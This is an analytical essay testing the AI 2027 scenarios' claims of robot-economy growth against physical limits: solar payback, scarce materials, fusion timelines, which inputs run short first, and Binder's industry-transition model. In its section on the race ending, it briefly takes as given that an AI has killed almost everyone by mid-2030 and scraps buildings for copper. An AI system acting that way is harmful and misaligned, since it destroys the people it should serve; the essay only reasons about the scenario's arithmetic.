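K is a sum over 36 production steps. Each step adds its share of the 10.4 days, multiplied by the time its equipment must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy used to build it. Making aluminium for the power lines accounts for about 3 of the 10.4 days, and a smelting cell takes 16 days to reach that point, so this step adds about 46 to K. The total is 154, which gives g = 0.054 a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Including the time needed to build the factories and process the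 materials raises the doubling time to 16 days.

### How far the design can be trusted

Nobody has built this system, and some of its parts exist only in laboratories. The best cells with two perovskite layers have turned 28 per cent of the light into electricity, but only in tiny samples. Perovskite breaks down in heat and moisture, so Binder covers it with a layer of aluminium oxide, which takes more energy to make than the perovskite. Factories make very little perovskite so far. TaiyangNews reports that VDMA expects tandem cells to pass 17 per cent of the market only by 2036, and these still use silicon wafers, with a second light-absorbing layer added.

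The battery is less proven, because its air electrode depends on a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours, and a year of service would require thousands. Binder calls this his biggest open assumption, but says simpler catalysts would only lower the efficiency to about 50 per cent.

If the panel took five times as much energy to make as Binder assumes, the payback time at 1,000 km would rise only from 10.4 to about 17.5 days, because the panel accounts for a small part of the original time. The design depends more on whether a film without glass or a frame can survive a year of wind, dust and hail on the ground. Even a lifetime of two months would matter little in an economy that doubles every 16 days, since more than nine-tenths of its panels would be less than two months old.

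The one-year lifetime matters more in an economy that doubles every year. Every panel in use at the start of the year would have to be replaced by its end, so half of all new panels would only replace old ones. This would still take little energy, because replacing the entire system each year would use 10.4 days of its output, or about 3 per cent of the annual total. Without recycling, however, mines would have to supply the materials for these replacements again every year.

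Iodine and caesium, both ingredients of perovskite, would be the scarcest of these materials. The table compares the amounts in Binder's system with reserves. World energy use now averages about 18 TW.

| Power delivered | Iodine | Caesium |
|---|---|---|
| 18 TW | 1.6 million tonnes | 60,000 tonnes |
| 100 TW | 9.1 million tonnes | 310,000 tonnes |
| World reserves | 6.3 million tonnes | At most 190,000 tonnes |

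The system would use up caesium reserves at about 60 TW and iodine reserves at about 70 TW, less than two doublings above present energy use. Yearly production would become a limit much sooner, because the 18 TW system would need about 45 years of iodine production at the current rate of roughly 35,000 tonnes a year. Seawater contains far more iodine than the reserves, but extracting it would cost more. Binder expects perovskites without caesium to work. Tin would run short at several hundred terawatts, and copper later, when panels covered a large part of the land.

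Binder's factories would also be quick to build. He used Claude to estimate that most would take two to three weeks, and the hottest ones, such as smelting cells, up to five. Today a smelter takes two to three years. Suppose the energy system could otherwise grow at 20 a year, doubling every 13 days. According to the delay formula from his earlier work, an average delay of three months would lengthen the doubling time to about 48 days, and a delay of a year to almost four months. A version with today's heavier factories but no such delays would double in 32 days.

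Slow construction would therefore rule out doubling in weeks but still allow the reference case's one-year doubling, if a light, short-lived panel works. Binder expects that making robots, vehicles and computer chips may be slower than making energy, because their supply chains are longer and harder to analyse from physical limits.

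## Fusion power in the scenarios and in actual programmes

Fusion plants would get their heat from joining light atomic nuclei. They would avoid the main limits on gas and solar power, since they would burn no fossil fuel, take up little land and run at night. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, fusion power arrives in 2029: "Robots become commonplace. But also fusion power, quantum computers, and cures for many diseases." The scenario doesn't give the plants' capacity, cost or reactor type, and it mentions fusion as an energy source only once more, in a footnote.

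"Commonplace" implies more than one plant. If it meant supplying 1 per cent of the world's electricity, fusion would have to deliver 36 GW on average by the end of 2029. That would take about 100 plants of 400 MW, the size of the first plant that the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) hopes to open in the early 2030s. In this ending, superintelligence arrives in April 2028, so AI would have about 20 months to build them.

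### What a power plant needs beyond a record shot

Most programmes try to fuse deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, at more than 100 million degrees Celsius. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas of charged particles that would cool at once if it touched a wall. A tokamak uses magnets to hold the plasma away from the walls of a ring-shaped chamber. Laser machines instead crush a tiny capsule of fuel so quickly that some of the fuel fuses before the rest flies apart.

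Researchers measure fusion experiments by their gain, Q, which is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to heat the fuel. Only the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California, has exceeded a gain of 1. It first did so in December 2022, according to OKDIARIO's *California fires the world’s largest energy laser*, and in April 2025 it got 8.6 megajoules (MJ) of fusion energy from 2.08 MJ of laser light, a gain of 4.1. Those 8.6 MJ equal 2.4 kWh, which would run a 1 kW robot for less than two and a half hours.

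Gain leaves out most of the electricity that the machine uses. NIF's lasers take roughly 300 MJ from the grid for each shot and turn less than 1 per cent of it into light that reaches the target. If a plant converted 40 per cent of its fusion heat into electricity, the gain it would need just to power its own lasers would be

Q = 1 / (0.4 × laser efficiency)

With lasers like NIF's, that is a gain of about 360. With lasers that are 10 per cent efficient, it is 25, but a plant would need considerably more to have much electricity left to sell. It would also have to fire 5 to 20 times a second, whereas NIF had exceeded a gain of 1 only ten times by October 2025.

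Tokamaks heat their fuel more efficiently, but they have to keep it burning for much longer. Their best gain so far is about 0.67, which the JET machine in England reached briefly in 1997. The French tokamak WEST held a plasma for 22 minutes in 2025, but without tritium, so it produced almost no fusion energy. A power plant would have to reach a high gain in long runs, and do so for most of the year.

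It would also have to make its own tritium, which decays with a half-life of 12 years and hardly exists in nature. CFS's plant would burn about 60 kg a year at full power, while the world's civil stock is about 25 to 30 kg, mostly a by-product of Canadian reactors. The usual plan is to surround the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium when it absorbs a neutron. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, and some neutrons escape, so designers add beryllium or lead, which release extra neutrons when neutrons hit them. Nobody has run such a system at the scale of a power plant.

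If the number of plants doubled every year, each plant would also have to make enough spare tritium in a year to start another. If a new plant needed 2 kg to start, the existing plant would have to make about 3 per cent more tritium than it burned. If the new plant needed 10 kg, the surplus would have to be 17 per cent, which is more than most designs are expected to achieve.

Neutrons also damage the machine, because they carry 80 per cent of the fusion energy straight through the magnetic field. They knock atoms in the metal out of place and make it brittle, so operators would have to replace the inner parts regularly. No test facility yet exposes materials to as many fusion neutrons as a plant's wall would receive, so engineers don't know how long those parts would last.

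### Where the programmes stand

The table compares what each programme first promised with its position in late November 2026.

| Programme | First promised date | Current date | Latest milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC, CFS's test tokamak | Gain above 1 in 2025 | Switch-on and gain above 1 in 2027 | Nearly complete |
| ARC, CFS's power plant | About 2033 | Early 2030s | Large order for magnet tape, September 2026 |
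| Orion, Helion's plant for Microsoft | Electricity in 2028 | "Initial operations" in 2028; full 50 MW in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest | Prototype reached 150 million °C, February 2026 |
| ITER, an international test tokamak in France | Mid-2010s | First experiments in 2034, deuterium-tritium fuel in 2039 | Seventh of nine modules in place, November 2026 |
| NIF | Gain above 1 by 2012 | Reached in 2022; no power plant planned | Gain of 4.1, April 2025 |
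| BEST, a Chinese test tokamak | Completion in 2027 | Completion in 2027, deuterium-tritium fuel by the end of 2030 | More than half assembled, October 2026 |

Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) uses magnets made from high-temperature superconducting tape, whose stronger fields allow a smaller tokamak. The company has tested 13 of the main magnets for its SPARC machine and found them almost identical, according to *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, a post on its own blog (Shankland, 2026). It designed SPARC for a gain above 10, so the machine could fall well short of that and still exceed 1. SPARC will not generate electricity, but its planned successor, ARC, should turn 1.1 GW of fusion heat into roughly 400 MW for the grid, according to International Business Times' *Hyundai Joins Bill Gates-Backed Fusion Startup Commonwealth Fusion Systems*. In June, CFS announced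 five peer-reviewed papers on ARC's physics (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026), but reviewers can check only the models behind the design, and SPARC will be the first real test of those models.

Helion compresses its plasma in pulses and aims to recover electricity directly from the magnetic field as the plasma expands, without a steam turbine. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports that the company has become vaguer about its dates and lowered one of its goals. Its prototype, Polaris, was supposed to generate more electricity than it used by 2024, but the stated goal is now only to show that some fusion energy can become electricity. The contract with Microsoft requires Orion to connect to the grid and begin operating by the end of 2028, but it is unclear whether that includes supplying power.

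Two plasma physicists also published criticisms of Helion's approach in 2026. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably couldn't produce enough fusion energy to cover its losses. The design also requires the fuel's nuclei to stay much hotter than its electrons, and Karl Lackner found that they probably would not. Helion replies that it recovers electricity more efficiently than older estimates suggest and that each pulse ends before the nuclei cool.

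Helion's margin appears to be narrow. Its chief executive, David Kirtley, says that existing power electronics lose 5 to 10 per cent of the electricity passing through them and that halving these losses could double a plant's output, according to UA.News' *Helion receives $175 million for semiconductors and another $50 million in investment*. Halving them would save 2.5 to 5 per cent of that electricity, so for the saving to double the output, the output before the improvement must be about the same share of the electricity circulating in the machine. The better electronics will not be ready for Orion.

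ITER has the longest delay, about 18 years according to Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor*. Leak tests in 2021 revealed cracks in the cooling pipes of a heat shield, caused by chlorine left over from silver plating together with stress from bending and welding. Workers had to replace 23 km of pipe and lift a module back out of the pit. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that assembly has since run ahead of schedule and that the last two modules should be in place by mid-2027.

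China's BEST has kept to its schedule so far. Global Times' *China's 'artificial sun' hits new milestone with research campus delivered for use* (2026) gives 2030 as the target for its first electricity, but the research plan aims for a gain of at least 1, and about 1.5 in the conservative case. Centrum.cz's *Čínské umělé slunce BEST je smontované z poloviny* notes that this gain excludes the power for magnets, cooling and pumps, so BEST would still use more electricity than it could make.

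The dates in the table also come from people with a stake in them. Investors put a record $3.8 billion into private fusion companies in the first eight months of 2026, and companies that promise early dates find it easier to raise money. According to Antena 3's *Miliarde de dolari pentru a prinde „Soarele într-o sticlă*, ITER's chief scientist, Alain Bécoulet, says no fusion plant will connect to the grid in the next five to ten years. He works for a slower, publicly funded competitor. Even if CFS's dates are right, its first plant will open after 2029.

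### What AI could speed up

Superintelligent AI would probably help most with design. At NIF, for example, simulations showed that a tungsten layer with sharp edges in the capsule's shell could make shell material mix with the fuel. Researchers replaced it with a layer whose tungsten concentration rises and falls gradually. *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026) reports that in two experiments the new capsules produced up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as the closest comparable shot. AI could simulate thousands of such changes and test only the best in experiments.

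Simulations can't yet answer every question about fusion plants. No tokamak has produced a plasma that gets most of its heat from its own fusion reactions, so nobody has measured how such a plasma behaves in a tokamak. SPARC could supply the first data from 2027, in time for a superintelligence that arrives in 2028. Tests of neutron damage are harder to speed up, because showing that a wall lasts two years takes two years at the neutron intensity of a real plant. A fast-growing economy could avoid such long tests by using walls that last a few months and having robots replace them, although the plant would stand idle during each replacement.

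Construction is the harder part to shorten. CFS began building SPARC in 2021, and construction will have taken about six years when it is finished. If plants took that long to build and their number doubled every year, 63 would have to be under construction for every one in operation. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess a fivefold speed-up for factory conversions. The same speed-up here would cut six years to 14 months and the ratio to 1.3.

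Even at that speed, a plant started in April 2028 would open in mid-2029. To have 100 plants by the end of that year, builders would have to start nearly all of them before the first had run, so a flaw like the cracks in ITER's pipes would be in every plant.

Superconducting magnet tape would also be in short supply. CFS's latest order is for 10,000 km, the largest ever for this kind of tape, and SPARC contains about half that amount, according to Khaleej Times' *US fusion firm orders record 10,000km of superconducting tape from Japan’s Fujikura* (2026). The company won't say how much an ARC plant needs. If each needs at least as much as SPARC, 100 plants would need at least about 500,000 km, 50 times the record order.

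Labour would be a smaller obstacle. The five sections of ITER's vacuum vessel that Europe supplied took more than 2 million working hours, according to 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*. If robots could weld as well as people, about 230 of them working around the clock could do the same work in a year. It took 16 years, so most of the delay must have come from things other than a labour shortage, such as design changes, inspections and repairs.

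### One plant, doubling every year

If the first 400 MW plant opened at the end of 2032 and the number of plants then doubled every year, there would be eight by the end of 2035, delivering about 3 GW. The robots in the reference case would by then draw 2,200 GW.

The 698 GW of solar panels that the world installed in 2025 produce about 77 GW on average. A 400 MW fusion plant that ran 90 per cent of the time would average 0.36 GW, so it would take 213 plants to match that one year of solar installations. If the number of plants doubled every year, it would reach 213 in the autumn of 2040. Matching all the electricity the world used in 2025 would take about 10,000 plants, a number that would be reached in the spring of 2046.

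Nuclear fission, which splits heavy nuclei, offers the best precedent for how fast a fleet of large reactors can grow. French nuclear output rose from about 61 TWh in 1980 to 224 TWh in 1985, and in 1981 alone the country connected eight reactors to the grid. American output grew faster in percentage terms, from 22 TWh in 1970 to 173 TWh in 1975, because it started from a lower base.

| Pace of growth | Doubling time | Fusion matches the solar panels installed in 2025 |
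|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 1 year | Autumn 2040 |
| American fission, 1970–1975 | 1.7 years | End of 2045 |
| French fission, 1980–1985 | 2.7 years | 2053 |

These were exceptional periods. France had copied an American design that already worked, the state-owned utility ordered the reactors in large batches, and growth slowed once nuclear plants supplied most of the country's electricity.

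The record is more encouraging about how much industry can build. In each of 1984 and 1985, countries connected 33 fission reactors with a total capacity of about 30 GW, close to that of the 100 fusion plants needed to supply 1 per cent of world electricity. But most of those reactors had been under construction for more than five years. A superintelligence that could build fusion plants in large batches would save much more time than one that only doubled their number quickly. If 100 plants opened together at the end of 2032, fusion would match the 2025 solar installations in early 2034, more than six years sooner.

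### Why Binder leaves fusion out

Binder bases his fastest-growing energy system on solar power, although he finds that fossil fuel and nuclear plants could in principle also generate as much energy as was used to build them within days or weeks. He rejects fission because large plants take too long to build. He expects fusion plants to take even longer and considers the technology speculative.

His objection to construction times is the stronger of these reasons. His own solar design also depends on technology that is not yet mass-produced, but engineers can test a square metre of film or a single battery cell within weeks and improve it many times a year. A fusion plant works only as a whole, and each attempt takes years. A small, cheap fusion machine that factories could mass-produce would weaken the objection. The machine Helion is trying to build is closer to this than ITER, but its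 physics is less proven.

Fusion would become more attractive after about five doublings of world energy use, to roughly 580 TW, when solar farms would start to run out of land. Fusion plants could produce that much power on far less land, but nearly all of their energy would end up as heat in the air and oceans. Spread over the Earth's surface, this heat would be about 1.1 watts per square metre, half the warming effect of the carbon dioxide that people have added so far.

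## Working out which input binds first

Fusion plants would come too late for the first doublings of the reference case, so growth would have to rely on inputs that industry already produces. The crossing-time formula gives the date when the robot economy would need the whole world supply of each input.

### All the inputs in one ranking

The robots-only count covers what 12 million robots a year and their assembly plants need, plus 1 kW of power for each robot. The whole-economy count also includes an estimate of the other capital that comes with the robots. American industry has about 150 million workers. If every robot gets the buildings, machines and power lines that one of those workers has now, 12 million robots need 8 per cent of American capital. The United States uses about 14 per cent of the world's electricity. If its share of the world's capital is similar, the robot economy in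 its first year adds about 1 per cent to the world's in-use stock of each material and to world electricity use. That 1 per cent includes homes and shops that such an economy would hardly need, so the calculation does not add the robots' own metal and power.

The table uses China's average growth from 2000 to 2020 for steel and China's growth from 2000 to 2010 for aluminium. For new electricity it uses the growth of solar installations since 2000, because solar panels now provide about three-quarters of the increase. It uses the average rate over the past century for copper, the rates since 1994 for lithium and rare earths, and the growth that Siemens Energy plans for gas turbines.

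| Input | World output now | Growth of supply per year | First-year demand, robots only | First-year demand, whole economy | Crossing, robots only | Crossing, whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision reducers | Enough for 500,000 humanoids | No record | 2,400% of output | 2,400% | At once | At once |
| Gas turbines | 60 GW | 13% | 22% | 66% | Summer 2031 | Autumn 2029 |
| Dysprosium | About 2,100 tonnes | 6% | 60% | At least 60% | Autumn 2029 | Autumn 2029 or earlier |
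| Copper | 23 million tonnes | 2.8% | 0.3% | 35% | Autumn 2037 | Summer 2030 |
| Lithium | 290,000 tonnes | 13% | 4% | 30% | Summer 2034 | Early 2031 |
| New electricity | 849 TWh added | 37% | 12% | 37% | Mid-2034 | Summer 2031 |
| Neodymium and praseodymium | About 75,000 tonnes | 6% | 16% | At least 16% | Late 2031 | Late 2031 or earlier |
| Steel | 1,850 million tonnes | 11% | 0.1% | 18% | Early 2041 | Late 2031 |
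| Aluminium | 74 million tonnes | 19% | 0.3% | 15% | Late 2039 | Autumn 2032 |

The turbine figures assume that gas supplies all the new power, while the whole-economy lithium figure assumes that solar panels with a day of battery storage supply it. The two rows are therefore alternatives.

Copper moves the most between the two counts, from seventh place to fourth. A robot contains about 6 kg of copper, but the whole-economy count also includes the capital that comes with each robot, which contains about 670 kg. Reducers and dysprosium stay near the top on both counts because they go mainly into the robots themselves.

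The 1 per cent is a rough figure. If the robot economy started with a tenth of that capital, copper would run short in early 2034, three and a half years later than in the original case. Electricity would run short in 2037, six years later than in the original case, and would become the last input to run short because solar output would have had longer to grow.

An early crossing date also matters less if the input has a substitute. Car engines or solar panels can replace gas turbines, and sodium batteries can replace lithium ones. Manufacturers can make magnets with little dysprosium, and new machine shops can make reducers within about a year. Aluminium can replace most copper, but smelting it takes a lot of electricity. Many of these substitutes raise demand for electricity, which has no substitute.

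### Other doubling times

The next table repeats the whole-economy calculation with the same starting demand and three doubling times. The times run from the end of 2028.

| Input | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every year | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision reducers | At once | At once | At once |
| Gas turbines | 1.9 years | 0.7 years | 2 months |
| Dysprosium | 1.8 years | 0.8 years | 2 months |
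| Copper | 3.3 years | 1.6 years | 4.6 months |
| Lithium | 5.5 years | 2.1 years | 5.5 months |
| New electricity | 31 years | 2.6 years | 4.8 months |
| Neodymium and praseodymium | 6.4 years | 2.9 years | 8.1 months |
| Steel | 7.2 years | 2.9 years | 7.8 months |
| Aluminium | 11 years | 3.7 years | 8.8 months |

If the robot economy doubled every two years, electricity would be the last input to run short. Solar installations have doubled every 2.2 years, so electricity demand would outgrow them only slowly. Mining would be the main constraint. Copper would still run short in 2032, because copper mining has never grown at close to that pace.

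With a three-month doubling time, the world would run short of everything in the table within nine months. Past growth rates hardly matter at that speed, and the order in which inputs run short depends almost entirely on the share of each input's output that the robots need at the start. Electricity moves ahead of lithium in that order, and steel ahead of neodymium.

Construction time would be an even bigger problem. A steel mill takes about two years to build, which is eight doublings if output doubles every three months, so the mills under construction would need 255 times the capacity of those in operation. If output doubled every two years, they would need only as much capacity as the operating mills. Growth this fast therefore requires different kinds of mills and power plants, such as Binder's light solar film, however much metal is available.

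### Binder's model of the transition

The ranking assumes that each industry grows as it has in the past. In the second part of his series, Binder drops that assumption and models how fast the American economy could shift to its fastest-growing mix of industries if AI could do all the work and people directed output towards expansion. He uses 71 industries because the version with 398 takes too long to solve.

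The model extends his balance equation. Let k be the most that each industry could produce with its present equipment and x what it actually produces. The other letters mean the same as before: A is what production uses up, D what wears out, B the capital each industry needs, and c consumption. The economy then has to satisfy

B(dk/dt) + Dk ≤ x − Ax − c, and x ≤ k

New and replacement capital can't exceed the output left after production inputs and consumption, and no industry can produce more than its equipment allows. Binder holds consumption at today's level, so nobody becomes poorer, and looks for the fastest growth path. The final goal hardly changes this path because, by the turnpike theorem, an economy with a distant goal should first reach its fastest-growing mix of industries and turn towards the goal only near the end, as a driver on a long trip takes the motorway for most of the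 way.

Machinery and metals double within months, and construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities, which are mostly electricity, are the slowest to double of the industries that matter for growth. Binder uses utility output to measure the size of the whole economy, since everything needs energy.

| Electricity output compared with today | Free labour, normal hours | Robots and computing priced, normal hours | Robots and computing priced, emergency utilization |
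|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.1 years | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 5.8 years | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.2 years | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

At emergency utilization, the third doubling takes 1.1 years, close to the one-year limit for this version of the economy. The first takes more than twice as long, because the country starts with too few machine makers and too many consumer industries.

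These times assume that new capital starts producing immediately and that people hold consumption at today's level. The next table adds construction delays and a limit on saving, both at emergency utilization.

| Share of output saved | Construction delay | First doubling of electricity | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 years | Another 1.9 years |
| 50% | Half a year | 4.3 years | Another 2.3 years |
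| 50% | One year | 5.8 years | Another 2.6 years |
| 30% | None | 3.8 years | Another 2.8 years |
| 30% | Half a year | 5.3 years | Another 3.2 years |
| 30% | One year | 6.7 years | More than 3.3 years |

In his article, Binder rounds the middle case to about four years for the first doubling and two for the second. Saving more than about 70 per cent of output doesn't help, because the industries that make machines and buildings can't expand fast enough to use the extra money.

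Electricity output is slow to expand for three reasons. First, the industry is already large, so the rest of the economy has little spare production to redirect into it. American machine makers, by contrast, are so small that a modest share of the country's steel and construction can double their output. Second, electricity needs a lot of capital. Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a capital intensity of 7.6 for today's electricity system, meaning $7.60 of plant and power lines for every dollar of yearly output. Even if power companies spent all their sales revenue on new plants and had no other costs, their output would grow by about 13 per cent a year and take about 5.3 years to double. Third, power plants already run for most of the week, so they gain much less from longer hours than building sites do.

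Tearing down or converting existing buildings would save a few months at most. The country has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, but people still need most of them, and many of the rest are houses, which are of little use for making steel. In *AI 2027*, the robot economy buys or cannibalises parts of the human economy. This result suggests that doing so would do little to speed up growth if people's living standards are protected.

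A doubling in 4.3 years would be growth of about 17 per cent a year, twice the rate of American electricity in the 1950s. If every country grew that fast from the end of 2028, world electricity output would double by the spring of 2033. On the whole-economy count, the robot economy of the reference case reaches the size of today's world economy only in early 2035, so Binder's model does not rule out the reference case on electricity alone. Electricity runs short in 2031 in the ranking because supply there grows only as fast as solar has grown, whereas in Binder's model the whole country puts half of its output into expansion from the first day.

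The number of robots fits less closely. Binder's model has about 20 million robots in the United States after four years and hundreds of millions after eight. Scaling the four-year figure to the world by electricity use gives about 145 million, compared with 260 million in the reference case at the same point. Binder's model therefore lags the reference case by about ten months, which is small next to the other uncertainties.

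The model leaves out several things that would slow growth. Binder applies the same construction delay to every industry, but mines take much longer than a year to open. With 71 industries, the model cannot show a shortage of dysprosium or reducers, because each is a tiny part of a much larger industry. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* treats delays in more detail, but it assumes that AI eliminates all the time spent on permits. It also leaves out the waiting lists of several years for turbines and transformers, because they reflect the number of orders ahead, not the time it takes to build one machine. Leaving them out is reasonable for an economy that has already grown large, but at the beginning a robot factory would have to wait or outbid the customers ahead of it.

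Other simplifications make growth in the model too slow. Binder keeps net exports at their present level, so the country cannot import extra copper or machine tools, whereas the special economic zones in *AI 2027* trade with everyone. He also starts from today's economy, although companies would probably have invested heavily in automation before AI could do every job. On the other hand, he assumes that robots and AI are fully capable from the first day, and he expects early construction to take longer than he estimates, because his estimates are for a mature automated economy.

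### Advanced chips

A reader of Binder's first post argued that the main obstacle could be doubling the output of cutting-edge chips. Chip making is very complex and has long lead times, so extra money may not make it grow much faster. The reader thought the shortage might not appear until around the fourth doubling, but expected chips to limit AI itself well before then.

Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chips are only a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, even if they cost much more than expected, and that the industry can make up for long lead times by building capacity early. He said he had not studied the question in detail, and that his method could miss a chip shortage because it counts chip makers as part of a larger industry. He also said growth would suffer badly if AI needed 1,000 times more computing than he assumes, though he expected that problem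 to be short-lived.

The most specific argument for a chip shortage concerns extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* puts ASML's capacity at about 65 machines a year, with lead times of 12 to 18 months. If demand doubled every year, a machine ordered today would arrive when demand was two to nearly three times as high. AI could do the engineering work 100 to 1,000 times faster and help train technicians, but ASML would still depend on specialised suppliers with their own limits. The analysis assumes no humanoid robots, so it describes the start of the reference case better than its later years.

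Chips for the robots would not be a problem at Binder's central estimate. He estimates that one eight-chip server replaces about 130 workers and one robot replaces about four, so 12 million robots a year would need roughly 3 million H100-class chips. That is about twice the computing capacity of the Colossus 2 data centre, and perhaps a fifth of the capacity chip makers add in a year. Dean forecasts that AI computing power will double every ten months, faster than the robots would.

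If each robot needed ten times as much computing, the first year's robots would need about twice the yearly supply. At the same growth rates, supply would take about five years to catch up. Carlsmith's estimates of the computing needed to match a human brain span a factor of 10,000, so chips could be the first input to bind or the last. The robots would also compete for chips with the AI that plans the factories. Production of ordinary chips is easier to expand, and the chips that control a robot's motors and batteries don't need the finest circuit patterns.

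### Magnets, mines and construction time

Dysprosium's place in the ranking depends on the country. The American zones in *AI 2027* could run short of it before they made their first million robots if China refused them export licences and they had no stockpile. A world total doesn't show this kind of shortage, which a political agreement could end within weeks.

Mines are the strongest candidate for the binding input between about 2030 and 2035. In the whole-economy ranking, copper runs short before the other large bulk inputs, and mining's past growth falls further below a yearly doubling than any other industry's. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts mining at only about 4 per cent of the supply chain for new capital, but this small share only limits the cost of mines and doesn't make them faster to open.

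Construction time could be the main limit on growth, since it affects the supply of all the other inputs. Copper is short if mines take three years to open and plentiful if robots can open one in six months, at least until the ore runs low. Building times for smelters, mills and power plants affect supply in the same way. Someone who thinks superintelligent planners could cut building times to a fifth should expect few shortages after 2030, while someone who thinks they could only halve them should expect copper to hold back growth for years.

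### Whether rising prices would stop the growth

Critics of these forecasts point out that the prices of energy and raw materials would soar once robot makers wanted large amounts of them for their factories. One reader of Binder's series expected the price rises to spread through the rest of the economy. If investing in AI paid very well, interest rates would also rise, which would hurt people with debts and companies that had nothing to do with AI.

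Binder agrees that the prices of physical goods would rise at first, because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. He expects idle factories to restart in response, and thinks more people might work in factories during the boom.

Higher copper prices would slow the robot economy much less than they would hurt neighbouring economies. At $14,000 a tonne, the copper in a robot costs $84. If the price rose tenfold, it would cost $840, about 3 per cent of a $30,000 robot. Across the whole economy, each robot comes with 670 kg of copper, which costs about $9,000 now and would cost $93,000 at the higher price. That would raise the price of a robot and one worker's share of capital from about $255,000 to $340,000, and slow growth by about a quarter. This estimate assumes that no other metal replaces copper, but aluminium would be far cheaper than copper long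 before the price rose tenfold.

The price objection is therefore weak as an argument about cost but partly right about quantity. A high price determines who gets the existing copper and encourages companies to open mines, but it cannot add much to the total supply for the first few years. During those years, the robot economy would grow by taking copper from house builders, car makers and power companies, until it needed the whole supply. The crossing times above therefore already allow for very high prices.

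The main disagreement is over how quickly supply responds to price. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* argues that people underestimate this response. Power generation is only about 7 per cent of the cost of a data centre, so technology companies could easily pay twice as much for it. If they paid $200 billion instead of $100 billion for 100 GW of plants, the extra $100 billion would equal about 20 years of the turbine makers' present investment. The essay predicts a more acute shortage of labour, since nobody can manufacture more workers, though a robot economy could.

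Events since then support only part of this. Buyers of gas turbines do pay much more, but in late 2025 GE Vernova still saw no reason to expand beyond its existing plans. Manufacturers respond to high prices by building new factories only when they expect those prices to last.

Supporters of rapid growth also argue that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes and better mining methods. One critic replies that the supply of good land did limit growth for most of history, which is why populations stayed near the edge of hunger. Both are right about the period they describe, but the economy didn't double every year in either period.

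Jones and Tonetti (2026) reach a similar conclusion to the critics by a different route. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, they argue that weak links, which are essential tasks that improve slowly, would hold back an explosion in growth. Their preliminary estimates are that the productivity of machines in important American industries has grown at least 5 percentage points a year faster than the productivity gains from labour and general improvements combined. Automation helps mainly by moving tasks to machines that keep getting better. Within a robot economy, the weak links would be physical steps such as opening a mine, and the growth rate would depend on how much AI could speed up the slowest ones.

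### Early, middle and late limits

The inputs fall short for three reasons, which would affect different parts of the *AI 2027* story. The dates assume the robot economy doubles every year on the whole-economy count.

| Kind of limit | Inputs | When it would appear | What *AI 2027* describes at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery times | Reducers, turbines, transformers, magnets, chip-making machines | 2028 to 2030 | Zones make a million robots a month and fill up by late 2029 |
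| Mines and grids | Copper, lithium, electricity, smelters, steel mills | Mid-2030 to about 2035 | Factories and solar panels spread over prairies and icecaps in early 2030 |
| Reserves and land | Copper ore, oil, space for solar farms | 2035 to about 2041 | Trillions of tons of material are in space by 2035 |

Companies can relieve delivery shortages with advance orders, stockpiles and converted factories. In the race ending, these preparations would have to begin before the zones open in 2028, while human companies still run most of the supply chain. A shortage at this stage would delay reaching a million robots a month by perhaps one or two years but have little effect on later growth rates.

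Mines and grids would limit growth more severely, because new mines could not open in time, however much was ordered. With a doubling time of one year, growth would run into this problem in mid-2030, just when the story speeds up. Covering the prairies with solar panels within about three months requires panel output to double roughly every six weeks, faster than the most extreme case in the ranking.

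In the race ending, the robot economy could also get around this limit by scrapping the world's buildings for copper, steel and aluminium, since the AI has killed almost everyone by mid-2030. The in-use stock of copper is 530 to 800 million tonnes, which would cover the robot economy's needs until about 2034 or 2035 without any new mines. Binder's finding that scrapping old capital saves only months doesn't apply here, because it assumes that people keep their living standards. Robots would still have to strip the wiring out of the buildings and melt it down. In the slowdown ending, this metal isn't available, because people survive and still need their homes and power grids.

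Copper supplies and land become limits only for an economy that has already overcome the earlier ones. If all its copper came from mining, it would use up today's reserves in mid-2035 and all known and undiscovered resources in autumn 2037. Its energy use would reach the world's present level in early 2035. After another five or six doublings, around 2040 or 2041, supplying that energy with solar farms would take all the land on Earth. The story in *AI 2027* has moved into space by then, so a shortage of copper or land on Earth would come too late to be a good objection to it.

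### Common errors

Several mistakes are common when people compare these forecasts with physical data, and each can change a date by years.

Copper runs short in 2037 if we count only the robots, but in the summer of 2030 if we count the whole economy. The 2037 date leaves out the power plants and mines that a growing number of robots requires.

Comparing demand with reserves instead of yearly output can misidentify which input binds first. *The AI Industrial Explosion* divides reserves by yearly output and gets 35 years for nickel, 43 for copper, 76 for iron and more than 230 for rare earths. Rare earth reserves would last the longest of the four, but dysprosium, a rare earth, is one of the first inputs to run short because the world produces only a couple of thousand tonnes a year.

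Applying a small industry's growth rate to a large one can make an input seem to bind much later than it would. Suppose the robot economy starts by needing 5 per cent of the American gas supply and doubles its demand every year. It would need the whole supply after 13 years if total output grew as fast as shale gas output did from 2007 to 2011, but after less than five if it grew as fast as the whole gas industry did.

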